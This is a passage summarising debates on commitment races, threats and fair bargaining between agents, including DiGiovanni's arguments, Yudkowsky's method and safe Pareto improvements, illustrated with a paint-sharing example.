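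After a conflict, both sides can usually name a deal they would have preferred. DiGiovanni argues that they may still have been right to risk conflict, given what they knew. One reason is private information. If Ben says he can easily buy paint elsewhere, Ana can't tell whether he is bluffing. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) gives conditions under which agents can overcome this problem by committing themselves and agreeing to reveal information only if the other side does its part. The other reason is that agents may commit before they know what the others have committed to, and then there may be no hidden fact to reveal.

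Many people propose making a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni thinks this prevents conflict only if nearly every capable bargainer does the same, or if the others choose their policies in response to yours. He sees little reason to expect either. Two agents can follow the same theory without being identical, so Ana's choice to be fair needn't imply anything about Ben's. She also can't assume that Ben will choose his policy in response to hers, since she deliberately avoided choosing hers in response to his.

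Yudkowsky's method of stepping down towards a worse deal that both agents can accept has a similar weakness. Suppose Ben is confident that Ana will back down. If he agrees to the method, she no longer has to fear getting nothing, so she may demand more. He therefore refuses. She could promise not to raise her demand, but she would have to prove what she would have demanded if he had refused.

DiGiovanni thinks the most promising technical approach, though not a complete solution, is "safe Pareto improvements", an idea from Oesterheld and Conitzer. The bargainers keep the same demands but agree to make any conflict less destructive, in a way that leaves neither worse off. CLR published a research agenda on them in April 2026.

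Some readers thought DiGiovanni was making the problem too hard. One suggested that Ana could read Ben's code and see that he would reject a high demand, or could learn from experience that most agents accept only fair demands. DiGiovanni replied that an agent that wants more can exploit this by committing to a high demand and letting others discover that it won't back down. The same reader asked why people shouldn't leave the problem to future AI systems, which ought to be better at it. DiGiovanni answered that a system might become powerful enough to face such bargains before it became good at them, and that its designers might already have built in a bad commitment. He expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to assuming that their intelligence or decision theory guarantees this.

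Samin is more optimistic. He doesn't think it matters who commits first, because Ana can respond the same way whether or not Ben has committed himself, by giving in just rarely enough that he doesn't profit. If Ben foresees this, he has no reason to commit. A critic replied that the two sides face the same problem. Ana wants to refuse whatever Ben commits to, so that he won't commit, while Ben wants to commit whether or not she would refuse, so that she will give in. Some considerations favour the target, such as the chance for several targets to cooperate, but others favour the person making the threat.

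It can even be unclear who is making the threat. *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers* asks why a responder who says "offer me at least $5 or we both get nothing" isn't making a threat, since she would be hurting herself only to change the proposer's behaviour. One reply was that the answer depends on what is fair, which nobody can work out from the payoffs in the game. If Alice and Bob are sharing apples, Bob can say that each apple is worth 2 to him and only 1 to her, but he could have chosen those numbers without wanting apples any more than she does. In the paint example, if five litres each is fair, Ana makes a threat when she holds out for 6⅔, whereas if Kalai and Smorodinsky's division is fair, Ben makes one when he holds out for five.
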